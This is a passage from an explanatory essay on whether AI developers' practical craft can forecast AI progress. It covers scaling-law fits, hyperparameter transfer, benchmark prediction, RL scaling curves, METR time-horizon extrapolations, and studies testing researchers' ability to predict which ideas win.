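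The team trained more than 800 such configurations at each of four model sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the best results and tested it on models of 268 million parameters, eight times the size of any in the fit. Then they checked how much of the search they had needed. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

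A scaling law describes the best loss a model of each size can reach. If a team tries four random configurations at each size, it may come close to the best at one size and miss it badly at the next, which scatters the points. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character (the unit of loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including one that good in the smaller model and a 73% chance in the larger one.

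Lourie and colleagues attribute the change to γ, the number of settings that effectively matter. They estimate that after M random tries, the remaining distance from the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Quadrupling the tries halves that distance if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell to about 1 as the models grew.

Other choices mattered less. Lourie's team counted parameters in six ways, and each gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the prediction's squared error by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it. This is consistent with Porian and colleagues' findings because they estimated how to split the compute, while Lourie's team predicted the loss itself.

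Craft intuition about settings helps most in small models, where an automated search can replace it using little compute. If developers increase text in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. A search of 256 small configurations therefore takes about 0.4% of the compute of the billion-parameter run. In larger models a search takes too much compute, but good settings are also easier to find. That supports Clark's and Kaplan's claim that progress depends more on persistence than on individual brilliance.

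The trend towards easier tuning might not continue. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Choosing a decent learning rate may be easy at that size, but Dial's team still had to find a fault that affected one run in ten.

Even with search, the team still had to choose the ranges and scales from which the computer drew its numbers. They also dropped the shortest runs from the fit because this improved its predictions on a separate set of models. They found that laws fitted to independent samples of 128 runs per size agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because each sample gave a different floor.

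A case study by Lourie and colleagues shows how much this matters. They asked whether to put normalization before each processing block ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"), a question that had once taken researchers nearly three years to settle. When they let each design have its own floor, post-norm appeared to win at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune at every size and did better at sizes close to those tested. That is a sensible judgement, but they already knew which answer the field had accepted. They write that the small scale "is informative, but requires judgment".

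### Turning feel into rules

Developers can't run hundreds of trials on a frontier model, so they find good settings on small models and apply them to larger ones. This practice, called hyperparameter transfer, lets engineers write down part of what they would otherwise judge by feel.

One way to choose training settings for a large model is to fit a curve to the best settings for smaller ones. Porian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size in models of up to 108 million parameters and fitted a power law to each setting. They then used the two formulas to choose settings for a model of 901 million parameters and trained it once. Its loss matched the trend they had predicted.

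The other way is to redefine the settings so that their best values stay about the same at every size. The best-known scheme, maximal update parameterization or µP, gives rules for adjusting each part of the network as its width grows. Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. A developer can then tune a narrow model and use the same base learning rate in a wide one. Theorists derived µP by assuming, among other things, that the network becomes infinitely wide while the number of training steps stays finite. Real training runs don't meet these assumptions, but µP still works well.

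Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) investigated why µP helps in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. In the kind of network they studied, µP differs from standard practice in four ways, so they tested all 16 combinations. Almost all the benefit came from one change, a higher learning rate for the embedding. They describe standard practice as lowering every layer's learning rate as the network gets wider. The hidden layers need this because each of their outputs adds up contributions from the whole width. The embedding only looks up one token at a time, so in a network 16 times wider it learns 16 times too slowly. Raising its learning rate also removed instabilities.

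Like Collins's laser builders with their short leads, developers who adopted µP benefited from a faster embedding without knowing it was the part that mattered. Once Kalra and Barkeshli had isolated the cause, any team could use a faster embedding without having worked with µP.

A model can also learn to predict how well a recipe will work from the logs of other people's runs. The Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for every run with the same model size and amount of text, however well its developers chose the other settings. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, trained a small language model to predict how far each run's loss would differ from the formula's prediction. They gave it the full settings from 3,225 public training logs from Marin and another open project. Its average error was more than 40% lower than the Chinchilla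 formula's on one project's runs and more than 20% lower on the other's, including runs that used up to ten times as much compute as any it had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a system could eventually learn from far more runs than any human researcher. It can't replace an experienced engineer, though, because they expect it to fail on a new architecture or dataset, and they left unstable and unfinished runs out of the data. It has therefore learned which settings are good among runs that worked, but nothing from the failures that an engineer probably remembers best.

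### Catching a failing run

An instability can ruin weeks of training, but some runs recover from a loss spike on their own. Engineers have to judge when to restart from an earlier checkpoint, since restarting too soon throws away good work and waiting too long wastes compute on training they will have to discard.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that deciding when a run has recovered still takes human judgement, and that the criteria are vague. It gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose developers reported that the loss curves showed no sign of saturation, a term nobody has defined exactly. Falcon's developers chose their learning rate by continuing whichever run was doing best after warmup.

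Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras looked for a reference curve to compare a training run with. They plotted the loss of models of different sizes against the fraction of training completed and divided each curve by its final loss. The curves fell on top of one another, which the researchers call collapse, if the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, learning rate schedule, and optimizer timescale (roughly the share of the training run over which the optimizer averages its updates). The Llama 2 models differed in tokens per parameter and optimizer timescale, and their curves don't line up.

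With such a reference, a team can train a small model first and check whether the large one follows the same path. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the compute. The researchers tried this on Celerity, a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. In the 1.8-billion-parameter run, a numerical fault made the loss depart from the reference curve well before it began to rise. An engineer watching only the raw curve would have seen the loss still falling, just more slowly than it should have been.

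Comparing a run with a scaling curve does much of what an experienced developer's judgment does. It can show that something is wrong but not what, so someone still has to find the fault and decide whether to go back. The comparison also works only within a family of similar models. A team that changes its architecture for every large run, as a company at the frontier might, has no reference curve until it trains new small models. The team also has to estimate the final loss of a run in progress, so an error in its scaling law could look like a fault in the run.

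### Data and design choices

Measurement helps least with choices about data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. A team that keeps its data fixed can therefore compare two designs by their loss alone. If the team changes the data, the losses are no longer comparable, as with Marin's Snowball. Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to research that holds the data fixed, and say that small experiments have limited power to predict the effects of changing it.

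Developers can measure how the make-up of training data has correlated with results across many finished models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained one predictor of benchmark scores on model size and number of tokens alone, and another that also used details of architecture and data. The second predicted better on all 12 benchmarks, with relative improvements of 3% to 28%.

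Some of the patterns could serve as rules. Training data with 15% to 25% code seemed to give a good balance between language and coding tasks, and models trained on more web text tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness. Many developers don't publish their data mix, so the researchers had models write thousands of texts without a prompt and sorted the results by type. For models whose mix was known, the share of web-like text in these samples closely matched the share in the training data. Outsiders can therefore estimate part of an undisclosed data mix.

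These are correlations, and teams that used more code may have differed in other ways. The 3% to 28% is probably also an underestimate of what skill contributes, because every model in the set came from a team competent enough to finish and release it, and the predictors did not include how well each team tuned its settings. If Liu and colleagues had included the failed runs, model size would have explained much less.

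The engineer still has to make decisions about new data herself, because there is no benchmark record for a source that no finished model has used. She has to rely on small tests and on reading the text, which may reveal that a source is repetitive or badly converted before any test does.

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less compute through better design. Correcting the split between model size and training text cut the compute needed by a factor of about six at Chinchilla's scale. Marin's change to a mixture of experts cut it by a factor of about six in theory and roughly three on the team's own chips. If the industry's compute grows at the pace Amodei estimated, a factor of six equals about 20 months of growth. Design choices can therefore move a forecast date by a year or more.

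These examples don't give a yearly rate, however, because each is a comparison with a particular baseline, and a team can correct the same mistake only once. Forecasting from them requires guessing how many improvements of that size remain and how quickly people will find them. Companies evidently believe that many remain. Lourie and colleagues cite estimates that experiments, not final training runs, make up most of the cost of developing a model.

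### Whether the craft can foresee the trend

One could take all this as a reason to trust developers, since the smooth curve exists only because skilled people keep choosing good settings and repairing faults, and those people should know whether it will last. With 4 configurations per size, Lourie's team had no curve to extend, and without Dial's repairs Marin might not have finished near its forecast. An engineer who has found every recent run harder to stabilise than the last has relevant evidence that a statistician can't get from the published points alone.

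Alternatively, the trend may average over the craft of so many people that no one person's intuition can predict it. Thousands of researchers at competing companies tune, filter and debug, and when one team misses an improvement, another may find it. An engineer who works on data has little idea what their own company's optimizer group will come up with next year, let alone what a rival's will. On this view, the trend is steady because it doesn't depend on anyone in particular, just as Farmer and Lafond's cost curves don't depend on one factory manager.

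Averaging cancels mistakes only when people make them independently, though, and AI developers copy one another. GPT-3 and several models after it followed the same mistaken rule for splitting compute between model size and training data. This held back the whole trend until DeepMind corrected the mistake, which produced a one-time gain. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that such corrections will keep arriving about as often as before. An engineer's intuition is unlikely to help predict them, because a mistake that everyone shares doesn't feel like one. The mistaken rule came from a scaling law developed at OpenAI, by a team that had more experience with large models than almost anyone in 2020.

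Kalra and Barkeshli traced a whole class of instabilities to one learning rate, and after that the problem was easy to fix. Before such a discovery, a hard problem and a real limit are hard to tell apart during a training run. This also weakens the first view's assumption that difficulty today predicts a limit tomorrow. Others have directly tested whether researchers can tell in advance which idea will solve a problem.

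The craft is most informative over a shorter period, when a large run falls short of its forecast. Anyone with access to the company's private results can notice the shortfall before the public does, but explaining it takes skill. The cause could be a bug, a poor data mix or the first sign that the curve is bending, and people who have debugged many runs are probably the best judges of which it is. Their explanation could be very useful to a forecaster for the next few months, until the team has repaired the run or failed to. Someone who wants to learn from a developer's experience might therefore do better to ask how the last large run compared with its forecast, and why, than to ask what AI will be able to do in 2028.

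## From falling loss to abilities and dates

A forecaster needs four steps to get from a scaling law to a trajectory claim. More compute must lower the loss, lower loss must raise benchmark scores, higher scores must mean that models can do real work, and the forecaster must say when. A public scaling law covers the step from compute to loss, and Marin's forecasts show how accurate it can be. The engineer who expects models to complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028 also needs the other three steps.

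### From loss to a benchmark score

Developers usually predict a benchmark score with two fits in a row. Marin did this for Delphi's three benchmark forecasts, and Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, describe a procedure of this kind in detail. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and recorded how badly each one predicted the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to that loss. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that turns the loss into a score:

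score = b + a / (1 + e^(k·(L − L₀)))

L is the loss on the correct answers, b is roughly the score from guessing, and a is the difference between that score and the best possible score. At a loss of L₀, a model's score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is at that point.

Suppose guessing scores 25%, a perfect score is 100%, L₀ is 1.0 and k is 10. Lowering a model's loss by 0.02 adds almost 4 points if the loss starts at 1.0, where the score is 62.5%, but only 0.3 points if it starts at 1.4, where the score is 26%. If all of a team's small models have losses around 1.4, their scores seem hardly to improve with training, and the team has little warning that a further drop of 0.4 would lift the score above 60%, the kind of late rise that researchers call emergence.

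Bhagia's team used small models to predict the benchmark scores of two larger ones, which had about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The small models took less than 1% of the larger models' compute. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the team predicted 51.3% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and the model scored 51.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the team predicted 52.7% and the model scored 63.8%. The forecasts came within about 2 points on four benchmarks and missed by about 7 points on average on four others. The team had already dropped two more benchmarks because the small models' scores on them didn't rise steadily, so it had good forecasts for four of the ten.

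Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found a law that links loss to the average score over many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined that paper's 46 tasks one at a time. Scores on 18 of them (39%) rose smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

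The 39% comes from one set of models, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the irregular tasks might show a trend with a different set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses, did show one. On CommonsenseQA, the first group's scores rose smoothly, while Gadre's rose erratically on a version with fewer answer choices. The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one dataset looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

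*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts the score Q directly from compute C, without using the loss, by the formula −log(Q) = A/C^α. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in compute halves −log(Q), so a score of 50% becomes 71%, then 84%, then 92%. The team fitted this formula to its smaller runs and used it to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 points, but it was 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

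Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors compound when one fit feeds into another. In the ARC-Challenge forecast, for example, Bhagia's team predicted too high a loss and then too low a score for that loss. Yet Bhagia's team also tried a single step and found that two worked better on the benchmarks it cared about most. By the rule of thumb for compute, Bhagia's targets used about 80 and 200 times as much as the largest of the small models, while Krajewski's team extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, which is an easier test. OpenAI extrapolated further still, predicting GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute. Larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems, even though the average improved smoothly.

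Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on public records of other models' training. After seeing the first fifth of a run, the network predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve an advantage by supplying the true loss. The curve's errors were also about four times larger on unfamiliar families of models, which is the situation a company faces when it changes its recipe between generations, than on repeats of familiar runs.

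Average scores and scores on some individual tasks therefore follow laws relating them to loss, while scores on the other tasks follow a looser trend. An outsider with the data can identify which tasks follow a law, as Lourie's team did.

### Equal loss and equal ability

A different regularity looks firmer. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. It found that two models trained on the same data to similar losses also had closely matched losses on test questions, even if one was a Llama-style network and the other had the quite different Mamba design. Model size, optimizer settings and context length made little or no difference, but changing the training data shifted the whole relationship.

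This result came out five months before the 39% figure, though readers sometimes treat it as a reply. The two results are compatible. Mayilvahanan's team measured loss on the correct answers, and a model's loss on a benchmark can fall steadily while its score stays at the level of guessing, as happened with Mamba on ARC-Challenge. The team's result also suggests that two different models trained on the same data to a loss no model has yet reached would have the same abilities, but nobody could say in advance what those abilities would be. Lourie and colleagues accept both findings in their later work on small-scale experiments, and note that researchers often can't predict the abilities themselves.

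Some older evidence goes against the match between pretraining loss and downstream results. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models beat smaller ones with the same pretraining loss by 2.0% to 6.9% on simple classifiers built on top of them. The researchers trained on artificially generated text until the loss converged, which developers of large models rarely do. Qin and colleagues used ordinary text and found that models of every size, trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text, fell on one curve of loss against results. But for tasks their small models couldn't do, such as GSM8K, they too measured loss on the correct answer.

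The dependence on data matters most when judging an insider's forecast. Companies keep their data mixes private and change them often, so an outsider can't apply a curve fitted on one company's models to another's. An engineer who knows the new mix can refit the curve, an advantage that comes from access to private results. Her craft helped her choose the mix, but she still needs the fit to learn how it affected the scores.

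### Limits fitted on older models

Forecasters also need to know whether a relationship fitted on one generation of models holds for the next. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with about 7,000 open models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They counted models after fine-tuning and RL, since those are the versions people use. They fitted this score to models from one period, usually three months long, and checked it against models from the next.

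On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the old limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. The researchers then evaluated about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The old limits still held for the best of these models, with most of the exceptions in mathematics.

The result supports extrapolation less than it seems to. The researchers deliberately left out newer models with more compute than any in the earlier period, so they tested whether the limit held over time, not whether it extends to bigger runs. A limit that ignored compute was also only slightly worse, with an average calibration error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the curve based on compute.

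A law that looks stable can fail, as happened with the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues also modelled how the limit for a 13-billion-parameter model changed over time. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, it rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, and from 3% to 94% on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. Someone who relied on a curve fitted to early small models would have been wrong by about 90 points on the competition problems. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new class of recipe could move any of their limits in this way. Month-long software projects depend heavily on reasoning, so they probably resemble the mathematics more than the knowledge test.

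### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of that kind of gain comes from RL. When Patel objected to Amodei in February 2026 that RL had no public scaling law, he was putting it a little too strongly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published a formula four months earlier:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The pass rate is the share of problems the model solves. R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how quickly the pass rate climbs. This formula describes an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, whereas the straight line in Amodei's reply, of scores against the logarithm of training, has no ceiling. The two can be hard to tell apart. The table uses an invented model that starts at 30%, has a ceiling of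 60%, reaches the midpoint after 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and has a B of 1. The line passes through the model's first three results.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate on the S-shaped curve | Pass rate on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 50,000 | 57% | 57% |
| 500,000 | 60% | 70% |

A team that stopped at 50,000 GPU-hours couldn't tell from these three results whether its model had nearly finished improving or had a long way to go. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports such a case with real models, in which researchers fitted both formulas to the early part of two RL runs and then kept training. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line. The model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. The forecasts stayed accurate for mathematics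 problems but were more fragile for coding and planning. This casts doubt on Amodei's expectation that RL will generalize from mathematics contests to many other tasks, though one small pair of runs can't settle the question.

Khatri's team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000, and the run then followed the prediction closely. The scale was impressive, but the team extrapolated by only a factor of 2, compared with Delphi's 300. The curve also applies to one model and one set of training problems, and the team checked it on held-out problems from the same collection. The team left for later work the agents that would carry out a month-long project, which act in several steps.

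The study also shows how much the ceiling depends on craft. Training and answer-generating software round numbers slightly differently, which disturbs RL. When the team raised the numerical precision of the final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. An engineer who had missed this fault would have accurately predicted the flawed setup's ceiling and underestimated what the model could reach. But the fitted curves also contradicted some of the field's assumptions. Several popular techniques that practitioners believed would raise a model's peak performance mostly helped it reach that peak sooner. Smaller batches looked better early in training and then fell behind, so intuition gained from short runs would have favoured the wrong settings.

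The results of RL also depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and that this link strengthened with more RL. The researchers could estimate the performance ceiling well only for models with 20 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about frontier models. Straight-line extrapolation has covered a wider range outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports extrapolations across up to a hundredfold more compute, after replacing the agents' average reward, which doesn't rise smoothly, with an Elo rating like those used in chess.

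### How expensive the straight line is

When a score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this implies from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. A hundred times more RL training had raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. A hundred times more inference, meaning compute spent while the model works on its answer, had raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so climbing from 20% to 80% through RL training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

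Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference is worth about as much as 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching that gain takes a million times more RL compute. Companies could afford the early increases because they started from almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Once a company uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies its whole training bill by 5.5. Ord judged in October 2025 that companies were probably close to that point, and that one more tenfold increase would end the cheap gains.

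In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, the writer agrees that using more compute on each answer often brings larger gains than more RL. But the reply points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and that Ord estimated his slopes from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe's slope was more than twice that of a widely used one. The amount of inference needed for a given result also falls over time. Models needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of a set of research-level mathematics problems in April 2025 and about 5 million in December.

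Both sides of this exchange worked from public material, and neither relied on intuition from training models. OpenAI staff could have resolved part of the disagreement by putting the numbers back on the axes. Those numbers are a private result that would take an afternoon to publish.

### From scores to work

No law connects benchmark scores to finished work. Gadre's team calls benchmark performance a stand-in for what users experience. Some of the gap between the two comes from the benchmarks themselves. Epoch notes in its reply that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to score better on benchmarks than their overall ability would suggest, and seem more brittle. Questions can also leak into the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by comparing 90 models' scores on the 2025 AIME contest with their scores on an older set of mathematics problems. Models released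 after the contest scored slightly higher on it than their older-problem scores predicted, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Forecasters of agents' abilities face the same problem. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a two-step method for predicting agents' scores through an intermediate measure of general capability. The score curve needs a ceiling. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the researchers set it at 1.67, based on what the benchmark's creators thought was the best achievable performance. The arithmetic is explicit, so a critic can rerun it with another ceiling, but the forecast still depends on a judgement about what is possible.

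A bigger judgement is what counts as doing the work. Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine, already write all the lines of software, so the share of lines that AI writes is not the same as a gain in productivity. Amodei agreed, and called having AI write 90% of the lines a "very weak criterion". He described a later stage in which AI does 90% of whole software tasks, including setting up computer clusters, testing features and writing memos, and a still later one in which it does all of today's tasks. He expects AI to move through these stages very fast. Patel replied that he saw no surge of new software. An engineer who says that AI will complete a month-long project without help has to decide which of these stages she means, so two engineers looking at the same benchmark scores could reasonably choose dates years apart.

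### From abilities to a date

METR avoids most of this chain by plotting models' time horizons against their release dates, without using loss or compute. Developers often cite scaling laws as the reason for their dates, but the best-known public method of forecasting dates doesn't use them.

In spring 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Going from 16 to 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, gives three doubling times, which differ in how far back the data go. The dates in the table are counted from March 2026, when METR tested the model.

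| Data used for the fit | Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 10 months: January 2027 | 20 months: November 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 15 months: June 2027 | 30 months: September 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 months: January 2028 | 45 months: December 2029 |

All three fits put month-long tasks before the engineer's deadline of the end of 2028, so the public trend supports her forecast at a 50% success rate, even without craft intuition. But a programmer has to finish more than half of her projects to keep her job. Suppose the engineer wants a higher success rate, and that models reach it only on tasks a quarter as long. Month-long tasks then require two more doublings, which moves the dates to July 2027, February 2028 and February 2029. Her forecast now holds under the two faster fits but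 not the slowest.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so its figure for Mythos Preview was a lower bound. METR also warned that its June 2026 figures weren't robust. If the true horizon was 32 hours, one doubling had already happened, and the three dates for a month of work would come about 3, 4 and 6 months earlier. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January doubling times are probably a little too short.

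These fits also assume that companies keep increasing compute at about the same pace. If all the growth in time horizons came from compute, and each tenfold increase in compute produced the same number of doublings, then slower compute growth would delay the forecasts. With compute growing by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of the threefold growth Amodei estimated, each doubling would take twice as long, and the fastest route to month-long tasks would take 20 months instead of 10. In reality some of the growth comes from better methods, so the effect would be smaller. Ord's line for o1 also depends on compute growth. A rise from 33% to 66% takes two years if RL compute grows tenfold a year and just over four years if it triples. RL compute could grow faster than a company's total compute while it was a small share of that total, but it can't keep doing so once it makes up most of it.

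Epoch AI's Capabilities Index offers a steadier trend. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which is reasonable because the scores tend to move together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that a few underlying dimensions explain most of the differences between models, and Zhang and colleagues found that only one of the three largest dimensions clearly rises with compute. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

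The index hasn't slowed in the year since Ord warned that cheap RL gains were ending. This is some evidence against his warning, though he allowed for one more jump and expected companies to keep gaining by letting models think for longer. Extending the trend gives a score of about 200 at the end of 2028. Nobody knows whether a model with that score could finish a month-long software project. The index can be extrapolated more reliably than the time horizons, but it is much harder to translate into the work a model can do.

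### Whether experience helps choose the fit

The choice among METR's three doubling times depends on whether the faster growth that began in 2024 will last. One argument for the fast fit is that companies began training models with large amounts of RL around then, so older data describe an outdated method. The argument for the slow fit is that RL started from a tiny base, so companies can scale it up this quickly only once. Farmer and Lafond's formula also shows that a short record gives a poor estimate of any trend.

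An engineer who trains models with RL may know that new kinds of task still produce large gains, or that her team took half of last year to find the compute for a small gain. Either would be good evidence about the next few months. But the useful part of her knowledge is mostly internal company numbers, such as the share of compute that goes to RL and the slope of its latest curves. A statistician given those numbers could choose the fit nearly as well. Her craft adds a view of why the slope is what it is, and whether a fault like Khatri's rounding error is lowering it.

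Developers have sometimes recognised a promising method early. Amodei recalls that in a 2017 document, seven years before o1, he named reaching a goal through RL as an objective that could keep scaling. This is some evidence for experienced judgement, though the document gave no date. Karpathy tried to build web agents years before the language models they needed existed, which shows how far off developers' timing can be.

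## Tests of practitioners' judgement

An engineer who prefers one training idea to another can find out within days whether she was right, so researchers can test that kind of judgement on many cases. Several groups have tested this since 2025, using people or language models as the judges. Others have compared developers' beliefs about their own speed with measurements.

### Picking the better of two ideas

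Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. A judge reads the research goal and a summary of each method, without the results, and predicts which method won on more of the paper's benchmarks.

Twenty-five researchers who work on language took part, with five assigned to each of five topics, such as reasoning or agents. They had written almost 19 papers each on average, and about two thirds had published on their assigned topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five judges picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about the same as chance.

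The sample of 45 pairs is small, though. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or about 15 percentage points, so the panels' true accuracy could lie between 34% and 63%. The result rules out judges who are right three times out of four, but not judges who are modestly and usefully better than chance. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take almost 400 pairs.

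When Wen and colleagues kept only the best judge for each topic, accuracy rose to 60.0%, or 27 pairs. They treat this as a ceiling because they chose the best judges by their scores on those same pairs. If five people guessed by coin toss on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The comparison is rough because judges who share opinions would have more similar scores than coin tossers, but the 60% is no evidence of unusually skilled judges on the panels. The judges didn't seem to share many opinions, since each agreed with the panel's majority about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five coin tossers.

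Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It picked the winner in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the majority vote, but that lead could easily be luck. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence, because the margin of error there is only about 2 points. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The system also got 63.6% right on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

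The 77% shows that the summaries contain cues to which method will win. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, experts could learn to use these cues with enough practice and feedback. These researchers had probably never had such practice, since few people make hundreds of predictions about other people's methods and then check the results. Some were misled by mathematical complexity, and the human judges often chose wrongly in pairs where the more complex method lost.

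It is less clear how well this result applies to engineers at frontier companies. Wen's judges qualified through their research papers, not through experience training large models. They read summaries instead of code and earned $50 for a whole topic. The 45 pairs were also harder than the rest, judging by the model's lower score on them. Ideas that fail outright seldom reach a paper, so the test didn't measure skill at rejecting them. Most importantly, the judges couldn't run a small experiment, which is the first thing an engineer would do.

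### Intuition learned from other people's results

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. They assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them and tested it on the rest. They presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winning idea both times, so independent guesses would be right 25% of the time. Training raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training.

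The learned intuition transferred only partly. One version of the model scored 67.5% on Wen's test set, but on recent results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the best version got 49% right and GPT-5 got 46%.

Training the models to explain themselves lowered their accuracy. Mule and colleagues' model scored 77.1% when they trained it to name only the winner and about 71% when they trained it to give coherent reasons first. In Wen's experiments, training on the model's own explanations cut its accuracy from 77% to 48%. One of Mule's versions learned to say that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. The explanations used in training may have been bad. But we would also expect accuracy to fall if much of the pattern is hard to put into words, as Polanyi thought much of people's knowledge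 is.

Papers mostly record successes, whereas much of an engineer's experience comes from runs that disappointed. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore used logs of 2,653 real experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A language model predicted the gain from each proposed change to a recipe, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its ranking of the changes and the measured ranking, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one.

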